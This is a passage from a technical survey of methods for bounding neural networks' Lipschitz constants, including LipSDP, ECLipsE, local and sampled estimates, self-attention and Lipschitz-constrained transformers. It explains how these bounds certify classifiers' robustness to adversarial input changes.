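The product bound is only one term of the average. The other terms multiply neighbouring matrices before taking the norm, so any cancellation between those matrices lowers the bound. However, the number of terms doubles with each added layer, so a network with 20 weight matrices has 524,288 terms.

Pintore and Després extend the proof to all operator norms and then improve the bound in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, which depend only on the absolute values of a matrix's entries. If |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value, then ‖ |W_D| ⋯ |W₁| ‖ is an upper bound on K. This is because each entry of the matrix |W_D| ⋯ |W₁| is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights, and switching units off can only remove paths. They combine this idea with the Combettes–Pesquet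 expansion by taking absolute values of the merged blocks and computing one norm per term. The new bound is never worse than either of the two it combines, but it still has 2^{D−1} terms.

They tested these bounds in the ℓ∞ norm on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. These networks are small enough to compute K exactly.

| Quantity | Average share of the product bound |
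| --- | --- |
| K, by trying every pattern | 14% |
| Combined bound of Pintore and Després | 29% |
| SeqLip's bound, in the ℓ∞ norm | 33% |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 45% |
| Product of absolute values | 55% |

How tight a bound is still depends on which weights are used to represent a given function. Pintore and Després built deep networks that approximate x² and whose exact Lipschitz constants are known. With one set of weights, their combined bound was exact at the depths they tabulated, while the product, SeqLip and Combettes–Pesquet bounds grew exponentially with depth. With another set of weights for the same functions, the combined bound grew linearly with depth.

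### A semidefinite program

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the search over patterns with a convex optimisation problem. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and two inputs that differ by δ. The inputs to the hidden units differ by v = W₁δ. Let z be the resulting difference in the units' outputs. ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1, so z_i lies between 0 and v_i. Therefore

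z_i(v_i − z_i) ≥ 0 for every unit i.

Now suppose that a number ρ and multipliers t_i ≥ 0 satisfy

ρ‖δ‖² − ‖W₂z‖² ≥ 2·(the sum over i of t_i z_i(v_i − z_i)), with v = W₁δ,

for all vectors δ and z, including pairs that no two inputs produce. For pairs that do occur, the right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖W₂z‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in δ and z. It is never negative exactly when the symmetric matrix with block rows

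(ρI, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂)

has no negative eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of the t_i. The entries of this matrix are linear in ρ and the t_i. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, for which reliable solvers exist.

For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the optimum is t₁ = t₂ = 1 and ρ = 1, and the proof fits on one line. If a and b are the changes in the two units' outputs, then

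δ² − (a + b)² = (δ − a + b)² + 2a(δ − a) + 2b(−δ − b).

The last two terms are the slope conditions for the two units, so no term on the right is negative, which gives |a + b| ≤ |δ|. LipSDP therefore finds the exact Lipschitz constant, 1, while the product bound is √2·√2 = 2.

For deeper networks, LipSDP adds up the same inequality over all hidden units, and the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each unit, and the faster but looser LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer. (The original paper also had a variant that coupled pairs of units, but a later counterexample showed that its bound could be false.)

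On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many units. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for the larger network. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into shorter pieces, bounded each one and multiplied the results. With pieces of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes. The split method has the same weakness as the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

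### Splitting the program without splitting the network

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use the fact that in LipSDP's matrix each layer shares nonzero blocks only with its neighbours. Such a matrix is positive definite exactly when a sequence of smaller matrices, one per layer, is. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, they start from M₀ = I and compute

M_k = Λ_k − ¼Λ_kW_kM_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀΛ_k,

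where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer k. Every M_k up to layer D − 1 must be positive definite, and the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_DM_{D−1}⁻¹W_Dᵀ.

If two inputs are at most 1 apart, the difference z between their outputs at layer k lies in the ellipsoid zᵀM_kz ≤ 1. The product bound passes only a radius from layer to layer, whereas ECLipsE also tracks how far z can extend in each direction.

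The decomposition is exact, but ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time. At layer k it solves a small semidefinite program for the largest c such that M_k − cW_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} is positive definite, which keeps the ellipsoid short in the directions that the next layer stretches most. The full program can accept a worse choice in one layer to get a better one later, so ECLipsE's bound is never tighter than that of LipSDP-Neuron on the whole network, though it can be tighter than that of LipSDP-Neuron applied separately to pieces of the network.

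A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of W_kM_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ, and solves no optimisation problem. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times over earlier methods, depending on the network and version. The small programs in the slower version still took nearly five minutes for the small MNIST network in the rescaling comparison by Kuang and colleagues.

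Three small networks show how the methods differ. Network A has W₁ = diag(2, ½) and W₂ = diag(½, 2), so it computes ReLU of each input coordinate. Network B is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, and network C is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. All three have Lipschitz constant 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product bound | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.87 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
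| SeqLip, exact search | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No method gives a bound below 2 on network C. With both units on, the slope would be 1 + 1 = 2, but no input turns on both. K includes that impossible pattern. LipSDP's bound can't be lower than K, because its inequalities also hold for a network whose units have any fixed slopes between 0 and 1.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and Combettes–Pesquet. They also concluded that its bounds almost equalled the true Lipschitz constants, because they were close to ‖W_D⋯W₁‖, which the paper treats as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Network C is a counterexample, since its ‖W_D⋯W₁‖ is 2 and its true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound on K, so the experiment shows that LipSDP's bounds were close to K on those networks, but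 not how close K was to the true constant.

### What a ball adds

All the bounds so far hold on the whole input space and ignore the biases. On a ball of radius R around the origin, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b has a pre-activation between b − R‖w‖ and b + R‖w‖. If that whole range is negative, the unit outputs zero throughout the ball. Its row in W₁ and its column in W₂ then have no effect there, and deleting them can lower the norms but never raise them.

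For example, let W₁ have rows (3, 0) and (0, 10), with b₁ = (0, −20) and W₂ = (1, 1). The product bound is 10·√2 ≈ 14.1. On the ball of radius 1, the second unit's input stays between −30 and −10, so the unit is always off. Deleting it leaves a product of 3·1 = 3, which is the exact local constant.

A unit that is on throughout the ball cannot be deleted, but its slope is always 1, which rules out every pattern in which it is off. If every unit in a layer stays either on or off throughout the ball, the layer is affine there, and the weight matrices on either side of it merge into one. For deeper layers, the method needs a set, such as a box or a ball, that contains every possible output of the previous layer. These sets are usually larger than the true range, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

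In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use these deletions during training. They find the units whose output is constant over a small ball around each training image, delete the matching rows and columns, and use power iteration to compute the norms of what is left. They also cap the ReLU, so that a unit held at its maximum is constant too and can be deleted. The computation needed is much closer to that of the product bound than to that of a semidefinite program, so the calculation can be repeated throughout training.

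*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies the layer-by-layer program to inputs in a ball. If a unit in layer k has incoming weights w, its input changes at most ℓ = √(wM_{k−1}⁻¹wᵀ) times as fast as the network's input. On a ball of radius R, the unit's input therefore stays within ℓR of its value at the centre. The algorithm uses these ranges to narrow the possible slopes of the layer's units, solves the program for that layer and moves to the next.

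Input bounds also narrow the slope ranges of smooth activations. If a tanh unit's input stays between 2 and 3, its slope is between about 0.01 and 0.07 instead of anywhere between 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never worsen the optimum of the full semidefinite program.

One test of the method used a random network of 30 layers with 128 units each and leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 for negative inputs instead of 0. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the bound from the most accurate version of the algorithm fell sharply at 1/25, and that of a faster version at 1/125. At the smallest radii, both bounds were almost exact, because they came close to the slope at the centre and no valid bound can be lower than that.

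Another experiment compared running times under a ten-minute limit on random ReLU networks with 40 units per layer. SeqLip gave no result even at five layers, where an exact search must cover about 10¹² patterns per activation layer, and the Combettes–Pesquet bound failed at 20 layers. LipSDP's running time rose steeply with depth, while the running times of ECLipsE and its local versions rose roughly in proportion to depth.

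On larger networks with ELU activations and a ball of radius 1, the local bound was sometimes more than 10⁷ or even 10⁹ times lower than the bound from LipSDP-Neuron applied in pieces. These are the most favourable cases, where the network is nearly flat on the ball. They also compare a local bound with a global one. The results depend on correct slope ranges, but two of the printed formulas are wrong. The formula for ELU's smallest slope gives too high a value when inputs are negative, and the one for tanh's largest slope gives 0.42 on the range from −1 to 1, although the slope at zero is 1. If software used these formulas, its results might not be upper bounds.

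For classifiers, a local Lipschitz constant can certify a larger radius than the product bound. On an MNIST network trained to have small derivatives, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large.

### Exact search on a ball

If only u ReLUs are undecided over a ball, there are at most 2ᵘ activation patterns to check, which is 1,024 for u = 10 and about a billion for u = 30. Exact methods try to avoid checking most of them.

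Jordan and Dimakis write the problem as a mixed-integer program. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and linear constraints tie that variable to the sign of the unit's input. This rules out patterns that no input in the region can produce, except that a unit whose input is exactly zero can count as on or off. In network C both units have input zero at x = 0, so the program still allows both to be on and returns 2. If the first unit had a small negative bias, the two units would never have input zero at the same point, and the program would return the correct answer, 1. Jordan and Dimakis guarantee an exact answer only for networks without such coincidences. In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, linear constraints can also express the size of the gradient, so standard solvers apply.

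LipBaB uses branch and bound. It computes an upper bound on the Jacobian norm over the whole region, then picks an undecided ReLU and splits the region by whether that ReLU is on or off. Each part has fewer undecided units and usually a lower upper bound. The search can discard a part once its upper bound is no higher than a slope already found elsewhere. If the search stops early, the highest upper bound among the remaining parts is still valid for the whole region. Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, as expected from the hardness results.

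### Why the gain fades on large balls

A ball fixes a ReLU only if ℓR is smaller than the absolute value of the unit's input at the centre. As R grows, more of the units' input ranges include zero. Once they all do, every slope range is the full interval from 0 to 1, and the local method has no advantage over the global one. For this reason, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend their global algorithm for large regions.

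Part of the loss occurs because the function really changes. In the two-unit example above, the second unit can switch on as soon as R exceeds 2, and the true local constant jumps from 3 to √109 ≈ 10.4. The rest comes from overestimating the ranges. In deep layers, ℓ is an upper bound that depends on all the earlier layers. If it is a hundred times too large, the method can treat a unit as fixed only up to a hundredth of the radius at which the unit could really switch. This helps explain why the 30-layer network needed such small balls.

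Local bounds for ReLU networks are much less useful on balls around the origin than on small balls around individual images. Without biases, every unit's input is zero at the origin, so no ball around it, however small, keeps any unit always active or always inactive. With biases, a first-layer unit whose weight vector has length 1 needs a bias larger than 55.4 in absolute value to stay active or inactive throughout the ball that contains all CIFAR-10 images.

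### Estimates from sampled gradients

The largest Jacobian norm over a sample of points, which Khromov and Singh used as their lower estimate, takes little computation for networks of any size but may be far below the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a randomised search for the steepest point, on their ten-layer network. It found a slope of 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1, even though the network had only two inputs. Using 5.77 as an upper bound would make a certified distance at least about three times as long as the true constant allows.

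In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) try to correct for the points that sampling misses. To compute their CLEVER score, they draw many batches of random points in a ball around an input and record the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima and use its upper limit as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the difference between two class scores by this estimate gives an estimated safe distance. The fitted limit can lie above or below the true constant, so, as Fazlyab and colleagues note, the method does not guarantee an upper bound.

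Ian Goodfellow criticised the CLEVER score in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are uninformative even though small input changes can alter its answer. For example, if a network first rounds its input, its output is piecewise constant and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sampled gradients are then all zero, so CLEVER gives a very high robustness estimate, even though a tiny change that crosses a rounding threshold can switch the class.

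Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by replacing the non-differentiable step in such networks with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so that rounding no longer hides the slope of the rest of the network. This handles input transformations that the evaluator knows about, but not steep regions that the samples miss.

Such regions can occur in ordinary ReLU networks even without rounding. The function 10⁶·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10⁻⁶)) rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 10⁻⁶ and is flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is a million, but there is about a 95% chance that 100,000 random points between −1 and 1 would all miss the slope. Every sampled gradient would then be zero, and no distribution fitted to those zeros could reveal the step.

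## Networks whose Lipschitz constant grows with the ball

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant on the whole input space, but some common layers have one only on bounded sets. The simplest is the gate g(u, v) = uv, which multiplies two numbers. Its gradient (v, u) has length √(u² + v²), which is the input's distance from the origin. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly R on the ball of radius R, and infinite on the whole plane.

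Gated layers usually compute both factors from the same input, as (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. By the product rule, the Jacobian is diag(W₂x)W₁ + diag(W₁x)W₂, and its norm on the ball is at most 2‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·R. If x is a single number and both weights are 1, the layer computes x², whose Lipschitz constant on [−R, R] equals this bound, 2R.

### Passing the radius from layer to layer

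In a chain of such layers, the constant of each one depends on how large its inputs can be, which depends on the layers before it. The calculation therefore has to carry two numbers. Start with r₀ = R, and for k = 1, …, D let

L_k = a bound on the Lipschitz constant of layer k on the ball of radius r_{k−1}

r_k = a bound on the size of layer k's output on that ball.

Then Lip(f; R) ≤ L₁L₂⋯L_D. By the origin bound, we can always take r_k to be the size of layer k's output at zero plus L_k·r_{k−1}, but bounding the output directly often gives a smaller r_k.

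Consider a network that applies x² twice to inputs between −R and R. The first layer has L₁ = 2R, and the origin bound gives r₁ = 2R·R = 2R². The second layer then has L₂ = 2·2R² = 4R², so the product is 8R³. This is twice the true Lipschitz constant, since the network computes x⁴, whose largest slope on the interval is 4R³. The whole factor of 2 comes from r₁, because the first layer's output never exceeds R², and using r₁ = R² in the recursion gives exactly 2R·2R² = 4R³.

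Errors in the radius compound quickly. Squaring the input five times gives x³², which has a Lipschitz constant of 32 when R = 1. The recursion gives 32 if it uses the exact output range at every layer, but 2³¹, about 2.1 billion, if it uses the origin bound. Doubling R multiplies the Lipschitz constant of x³² by 2³¹, so it is far more sensitive to R than that of a ReLU network.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

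A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vector x_i represents each token. A self-attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of all n vectors, multiplied by a matrix V:

f_i = V·(P_i1x₁ + … + P_inx_n), where P_ij is proportional to exp((Qx_i)·(Kx_j)/√k).

The matrices Q, K and V are learned, k is the number of rows of Q and K, and the weights P_i1, …, P_in add up to 1. This is usually called dot-product attention because the weights depend on dot products.

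Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Suppose that each token is a single number, that Q = K = V = 1, and that the three tokens are 0, t and −t. The first token has dot product zero with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is their mean, 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight from −t to t, and its output rises at a rate equal to the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, which is 2t²/3 + 1/3. This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers every input. This remains true when biases are added to Qx_i and Kx_j.

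The growth comes from the multiplications before and after softmax, which turns the dot products into weights. A token's effect on a dot product is proportional to the size of the other token, and the resulting change in the weights then multiplies the tokens again, so the slope can grow like R². Softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 regardless of R. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends this constant to every ℓp norm and reports a measured ratio of 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2.

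### Attention on a ball

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded the constant when every token has length at most R. With A = KᵀQ/√k, it is at most

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The bound also holds when the whole sequence, read as one long vector, lies in a ball of radius R, because every token then does too. If ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the bound for 100 tokens is 38.8 at R = 1 and about 3,470 at R = 10. In models that generate text, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, which reduces the factor 4n + 1 to n + 1.

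The factor √n arises because many outputs can depend on the same token. If all n outputs copy the first token, moving that token by δ moves every output by δ, and the output sequence moves by √n·δ. Castin and colleagues prove that the constant can grow at this rate. When V is the identity, it is at least √(n − 1)/2 for all n up to 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They found R²γ to be in the hundreds or thousands for the language models GPT-2 and BERT, so n stays below this limit for any practical text.

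A second bound does not depend on n at all:

‖V‖·(1 + 3‖A‖R²)·exp(2‖A‖R²).

When all norms and R equal 1, this bound is 29.6, which is tighter than the first bound for inputs of 59 or more tokens. At R = 10 it is about 10⁸⁹, so only the first bound is useful.

The slope grows like R² only for special inputs. If we scale up a fixed sequence, each token eventually puts nearly all its weight on one other token, and Castin and colleagues show that the slope then settles at no more than ‖V‖√n. The exceptions are sequences with ties for the largest dot product, such as 0, t and −t. The set of these sequences has zero volume, but a certificate has to cover it and the steep region around it.

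Castin and colleagues measured the slope of single attention layers in BERT and an untrained GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. On this text the slope grew roughly like n^{1/4}, where n is the number of tokens, while on inputs built to be difficult it grew like √n. In trained GPT-2 the growth could exceed √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. These slopes were measured at sampled inputs, so they are lower estimates of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

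### Normalisation resets the radius

In most transformers, a normalisation layer precedes each attention layer and limits the size of its inputs. RMSNorm divides each token by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. If all the scales are 1 and tokens have 768 coordinates, as in BERT, every output has length √768 ≈ 27.7. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the coordinates, then adds a learned offset. The radius for the next layer therefore depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters, regardless of the size of the original input, and the recursion for the radius restarts at each normalisation layer.

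The drawback of this normalization is a steep slope near zero, because dividing vectors by their length maps two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions to points far apart. Software adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero, which also limits the slope. *ROAD* (2026) uses the resulting bounds to analyse part of a transformer. An RMSNorm layer has slope at most w/√ε and outputs of length at most w√d, where w is the largest learned scale and d is the number of coordinates. With w = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the slope at zero is 316. Multiplying the slopes of 24 such layers gives 10⁶⁰, even before including the network's other weights.

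Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that the slope of LayerNorm at a given input is at most 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the input's coordinates. When this variance is large, the layer reduces the network's slope, and Than argues that many such layers lower the Lipschitz constant exponentially. The argument requires large variance, but a vector whose coordinates are all equal has zero variance, so the bound over the whole space is 1/√ε, whatever the variance of typical inputs.

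Castin and colleagues point out that RMSNorm followed by attention equals projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with rescaled matrices, so their bound with R = 1 applies to the attention step. Bounding both steps together requires multiplying that bound by 1/‖x‖, the slope of the projection at x.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance, making P_ij proportional to exp(−c_ij), where c_ij is the squared distance between Wx_i and Wx_j, divided by √k. A token is at distance zero from itself, so its own weight is proportional to 1, while a distant token's weight shrinks much faster than its squared distance grows. For n tokens, the weighted average of c_ij over j is at most z, where z·exp(z + 1) = n − 1. This bound is about 2.6 for 100 tokens and 4.4 for 1,000. The variance, which is unbounded in dot-product attention, is therefore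 bounded for inputs of any magnitude.

For fixed weights, the layer's Lipschitz constant grows at most like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and like √n·log n in the Euclidean norm. The same matrix W has to act on both tokens, because with two different matrices the layer is again not Lipschitz.

Kim and colleagues tested this by predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, with a fixed learning rate. They measured negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The ordinary transformer's best score was 1.017, with 8 layers, and it failed to train with more than 10. Distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, gave 1.029 with 16. The limit therefore worsened the score only slightly but required more layers. Kim and colleagues proved bounds only for the attention layers,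 not for the whole network.

### Bounding a whole transformer

LipsFormer, an image transformer that Xianbiao Qi and coworkers published in 2023, changes every component that lacks a usable Lipschitz constant. Its normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, its attention compares tokens by the angle between them, and it scales each block's contribution by learned factors that start small. It does not limit how large the weights can grow during training.

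Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed all normalisation and capped the weight norms after every training step. They measure a token by its root mean square and a sequence by its largest token, and use the corresponding operator norms. Their optimiser, Muon, makes controlled caps possible because each of its updates has a norm of at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, is then enough to limit the norm, because the largest possible growth and the shrinkage balance at 1/λ.

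Their network has N residual connections, and each one outputs (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x) instead of x + block(x). If the block has constant 1, so does the combination. The attention scores have 1/k in place of 1/√k, and a factor of 1/3 offsets the fact that a token enters attention three times, through Q, K and V. On tokens of size at most r, attention has a constant of at most

max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

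where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest sizes of Qx, Kx and Vx. (Here k stands for the vectors Kx.) The full calculation is the radius recursion: one pass bounds the size of the tokens at every layer, and a second pass uses those sizes to bound the slopes.

The result depends heavily on the norm cap. If every matrix in an attention block has norm s, with sr at least 1, the block's constant can be as large as s⁴r². For r = 1, this is 1 when s = 1 and 65,536 when s = 16. Norms above 1 also let r grow from layer to layer, and the constant can grow as r².

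Newhouse and colleagues trained a small model on Shakespeare's text and larger ones on web text. They also tested their own version of LipsFormer on the web text. Accuracy is the share of correctly predicted next characters for Shakespeare and correctly predicted next tokens for the web text.

| Model | Parameters | Cap on weight norms | Proved constant | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
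| Shakespeare, capped | 2 million | about 2 | below 2 | 60% |
| Web text, capped | 145 million | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Web text, capped | 145 million | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Web text, capped | 145 million | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Web text, LipsFormer | 145 million | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Web text, ordinary | 145 million | none | none | 39.4% |

The model with cap 16 needed four times as much training text to match the ordinary one. LipsFormer's bound depends on a small constant ε in its attention. Newhouse and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶, but the official code sets it to zero, in which case there may be no finite bound.

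A constant of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful robustness guarantee. It is probably a large overestimate, since the largest activation in that model over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But small activations do not limit the slope, so this measurement cannot replace a better bound. The constant of 10 is also weak for changes of whole words. Two unrelated token vectors of size 1 are about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows the output to change by up to 14 when one replaces the other. This is only slightly tighter than the limit of about 16 that already follows from the model's outputs having size at most about 8.

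The software estimated spectral norms with only two rounds of power iteration, and the actual norms ended up about 10% above their caps. A certificate therefore has to use the actual norms rather than the caps.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, using gradient steps x − τ∇E(x). For a convex function E, such a step is 1-Lipschitz if τ is at most 2 divided by the Lipschitz constant of ∇E. If that constant grows with the ball's radius R, the largest permitted τ shrinks, so the step size depends on R while the Lipschitz bound stays at 1. The paper studies which functions these networks can approximate.

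### Certificates counted in character edits

All of these constants are defined using distances between vectors, but an attacker changes a text classifier's input by editing characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, the distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1, whereas an ordinary norm cannot compare them because they have different lengths.

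Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed Lipschitz constants with respect to this distance. Their method, LipsLev, applies to a convolutional network that turns each character into a vector, slides filters along the sequence, adds up the results over all positions and multiplies by a final matrix. Between layers they use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, in which deleting or inserting a vector costs its length and replacing it costs the distance between old and new. Each step then has a constant:

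- for the character vectors, the largest length of any of them or the largest distance between two, whichever is greater;
- for a convolution, the sum of the operator norms of the filter's matrices, one for each position it covers;
- for the difference between two class scores, the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

The product G limits how much one edit can change the difference between two scores. If the predicted class leads every other class by 2.7 and G is 1, two edits cannot change the prediction. LipsLev divides each layer by its constant during training, so G is at most 1.

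The table gives results for networks with one convolutional layer. Each row uses the norm that certified the most texts at one edit. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also find the exact robust accuracy by trying every possible edit, which on AG-News meant up to 85,686 variants of a text.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
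| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

Except on Fake-News, the certificate misses many texts that are robust to one edit. It is much faster than the exhaustive check, taking about 0.01 seconds per text on AG-News compared with 29 seconds, and the exhaustive check becomes infeasible at two edits. The constraint lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training gave 86.1% accuracy and no certified texts, with G around 450, while the constrained network had 65.6% accuracy and certified 10.7% of texts.

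*CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses randomised smoothing to certify robustness within an edit distance. It classifies many copies of a text with random parts deleted and combines the answers. If it deletes each part with probability p, it deletes all r replaced parts with probability pʳ, leaving the same text as the original would. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. For p = 0.9 and r = 3 that is 0.271, so the prediction stays the same if its class leads the next by more than 0.542. This method needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any architecture, but it takes many runs of the network, and sampling makes the guarantee probabilistic.

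LipsLev does not extend to transformers. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify another obstacle in the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before the network receives them. Changing one letter can alter the grouping, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for that step. They describe other verification methods that handle transformers, but these cover the replacement of words with listed synonyms, not arbitrary edits.

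## From a Lipschitz constant to a robustness certificate

The margin of a classifier F at an input x is the lead of the predicted class's score, F_y(x), over the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = F_y(x) − (the largest F_j(x) with j ≠ y).

To change the prediction, an attacker must reduce the margin, which is the predicted class's lead over another class, to zero. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. Dividing the margin by that limit gives the certified radius, the distance within which the certificate guarantees the prediction.

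### The certificate and its proof

Suppose F has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most L, and an attacker adds δ to x. Let a be the resulting change in the score of class y, and b the change in the score of some other class j. Then

a² + b² ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The lead of y over j changes by a − b, and (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), so the lead falls by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. It starts at M(x) or more, and therefore stays positive whenever

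‖δ‖ < M(x) / (√2·L).

The argument works for every j, so y remains the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the certificate in this form.

With a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566. The usual test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, about a quarter of that. A margin of 0.2 is therefore enough to certify the test radius when the constant is 1, and a margin of 0.8 is enough for any constant up to about 4.

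No formula that uses only M and L can certify a larger radius. If F(x) = x in the plane, then L = 1 and the point (0.8, 0) has margin 0.8. The nearest point where the scores tie is (0.4, 0.4), at a distance of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566.

For other norms, the factor 2^{1/q} from the section on fixed linear maps replaces √2. The ℓp radius is M(x)/(2^{1/q}·L), which is M(x)/(2L) for ℓ∞ and M(x)/L for ℓ1.

A separate constant for each pair of classes gives a sharper result. If L_yj bounds the Lipschitz constant of the single function F_y − F_j, the certified radius is

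the smallest value of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj over all j ≠ y.

For the last layer, L_yj can use the row difference ‖w_y − w_j‖ described earlier. The runner-up class does not always set the radius. If y leads class A by 0.8 with constant 1.4, and class B by 1.0 with constant 2, the ratios are 0.57 and 0.5, so class B sets the radius even though A is the runner-up. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that this certificate is exact for a linear classifier. Each ratio is then the distance from x to the flat boundary between y and class j.

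### A large margin can disappear quickly

Rescaling the scores changes the margin but not the robustness, as the earlier example of 100x and 0.01x showed, so a margin means little until the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 in the direction of steepest descent reduces that margin to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which is 30 times smaller, but this certifies its prediction within a radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance that removed the ResNet's margin.

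The ResNet-56's margin falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so every valid L is at least 146/√2 ≈ 103. Even the smallest valid L could not certify that image beyond a distance of 0.07.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured why certified radii are smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using a small network for 28 × 28 images. They compared that distance with the radii obtained by dividing the margin by the computed bound, the global constant and the local constant. For an ordinary network, the computed bound was 39.9 times the global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. The nearest adversarial example was 1.82 times as far away as the radius given by the local constant. For a network trained to have large certified radii, the three ratios were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. These ratios are approximate because they estimated both constants from the largest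 gradients they could find and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Still, most of the gap in the ordinary network clearly came from the computed bound.

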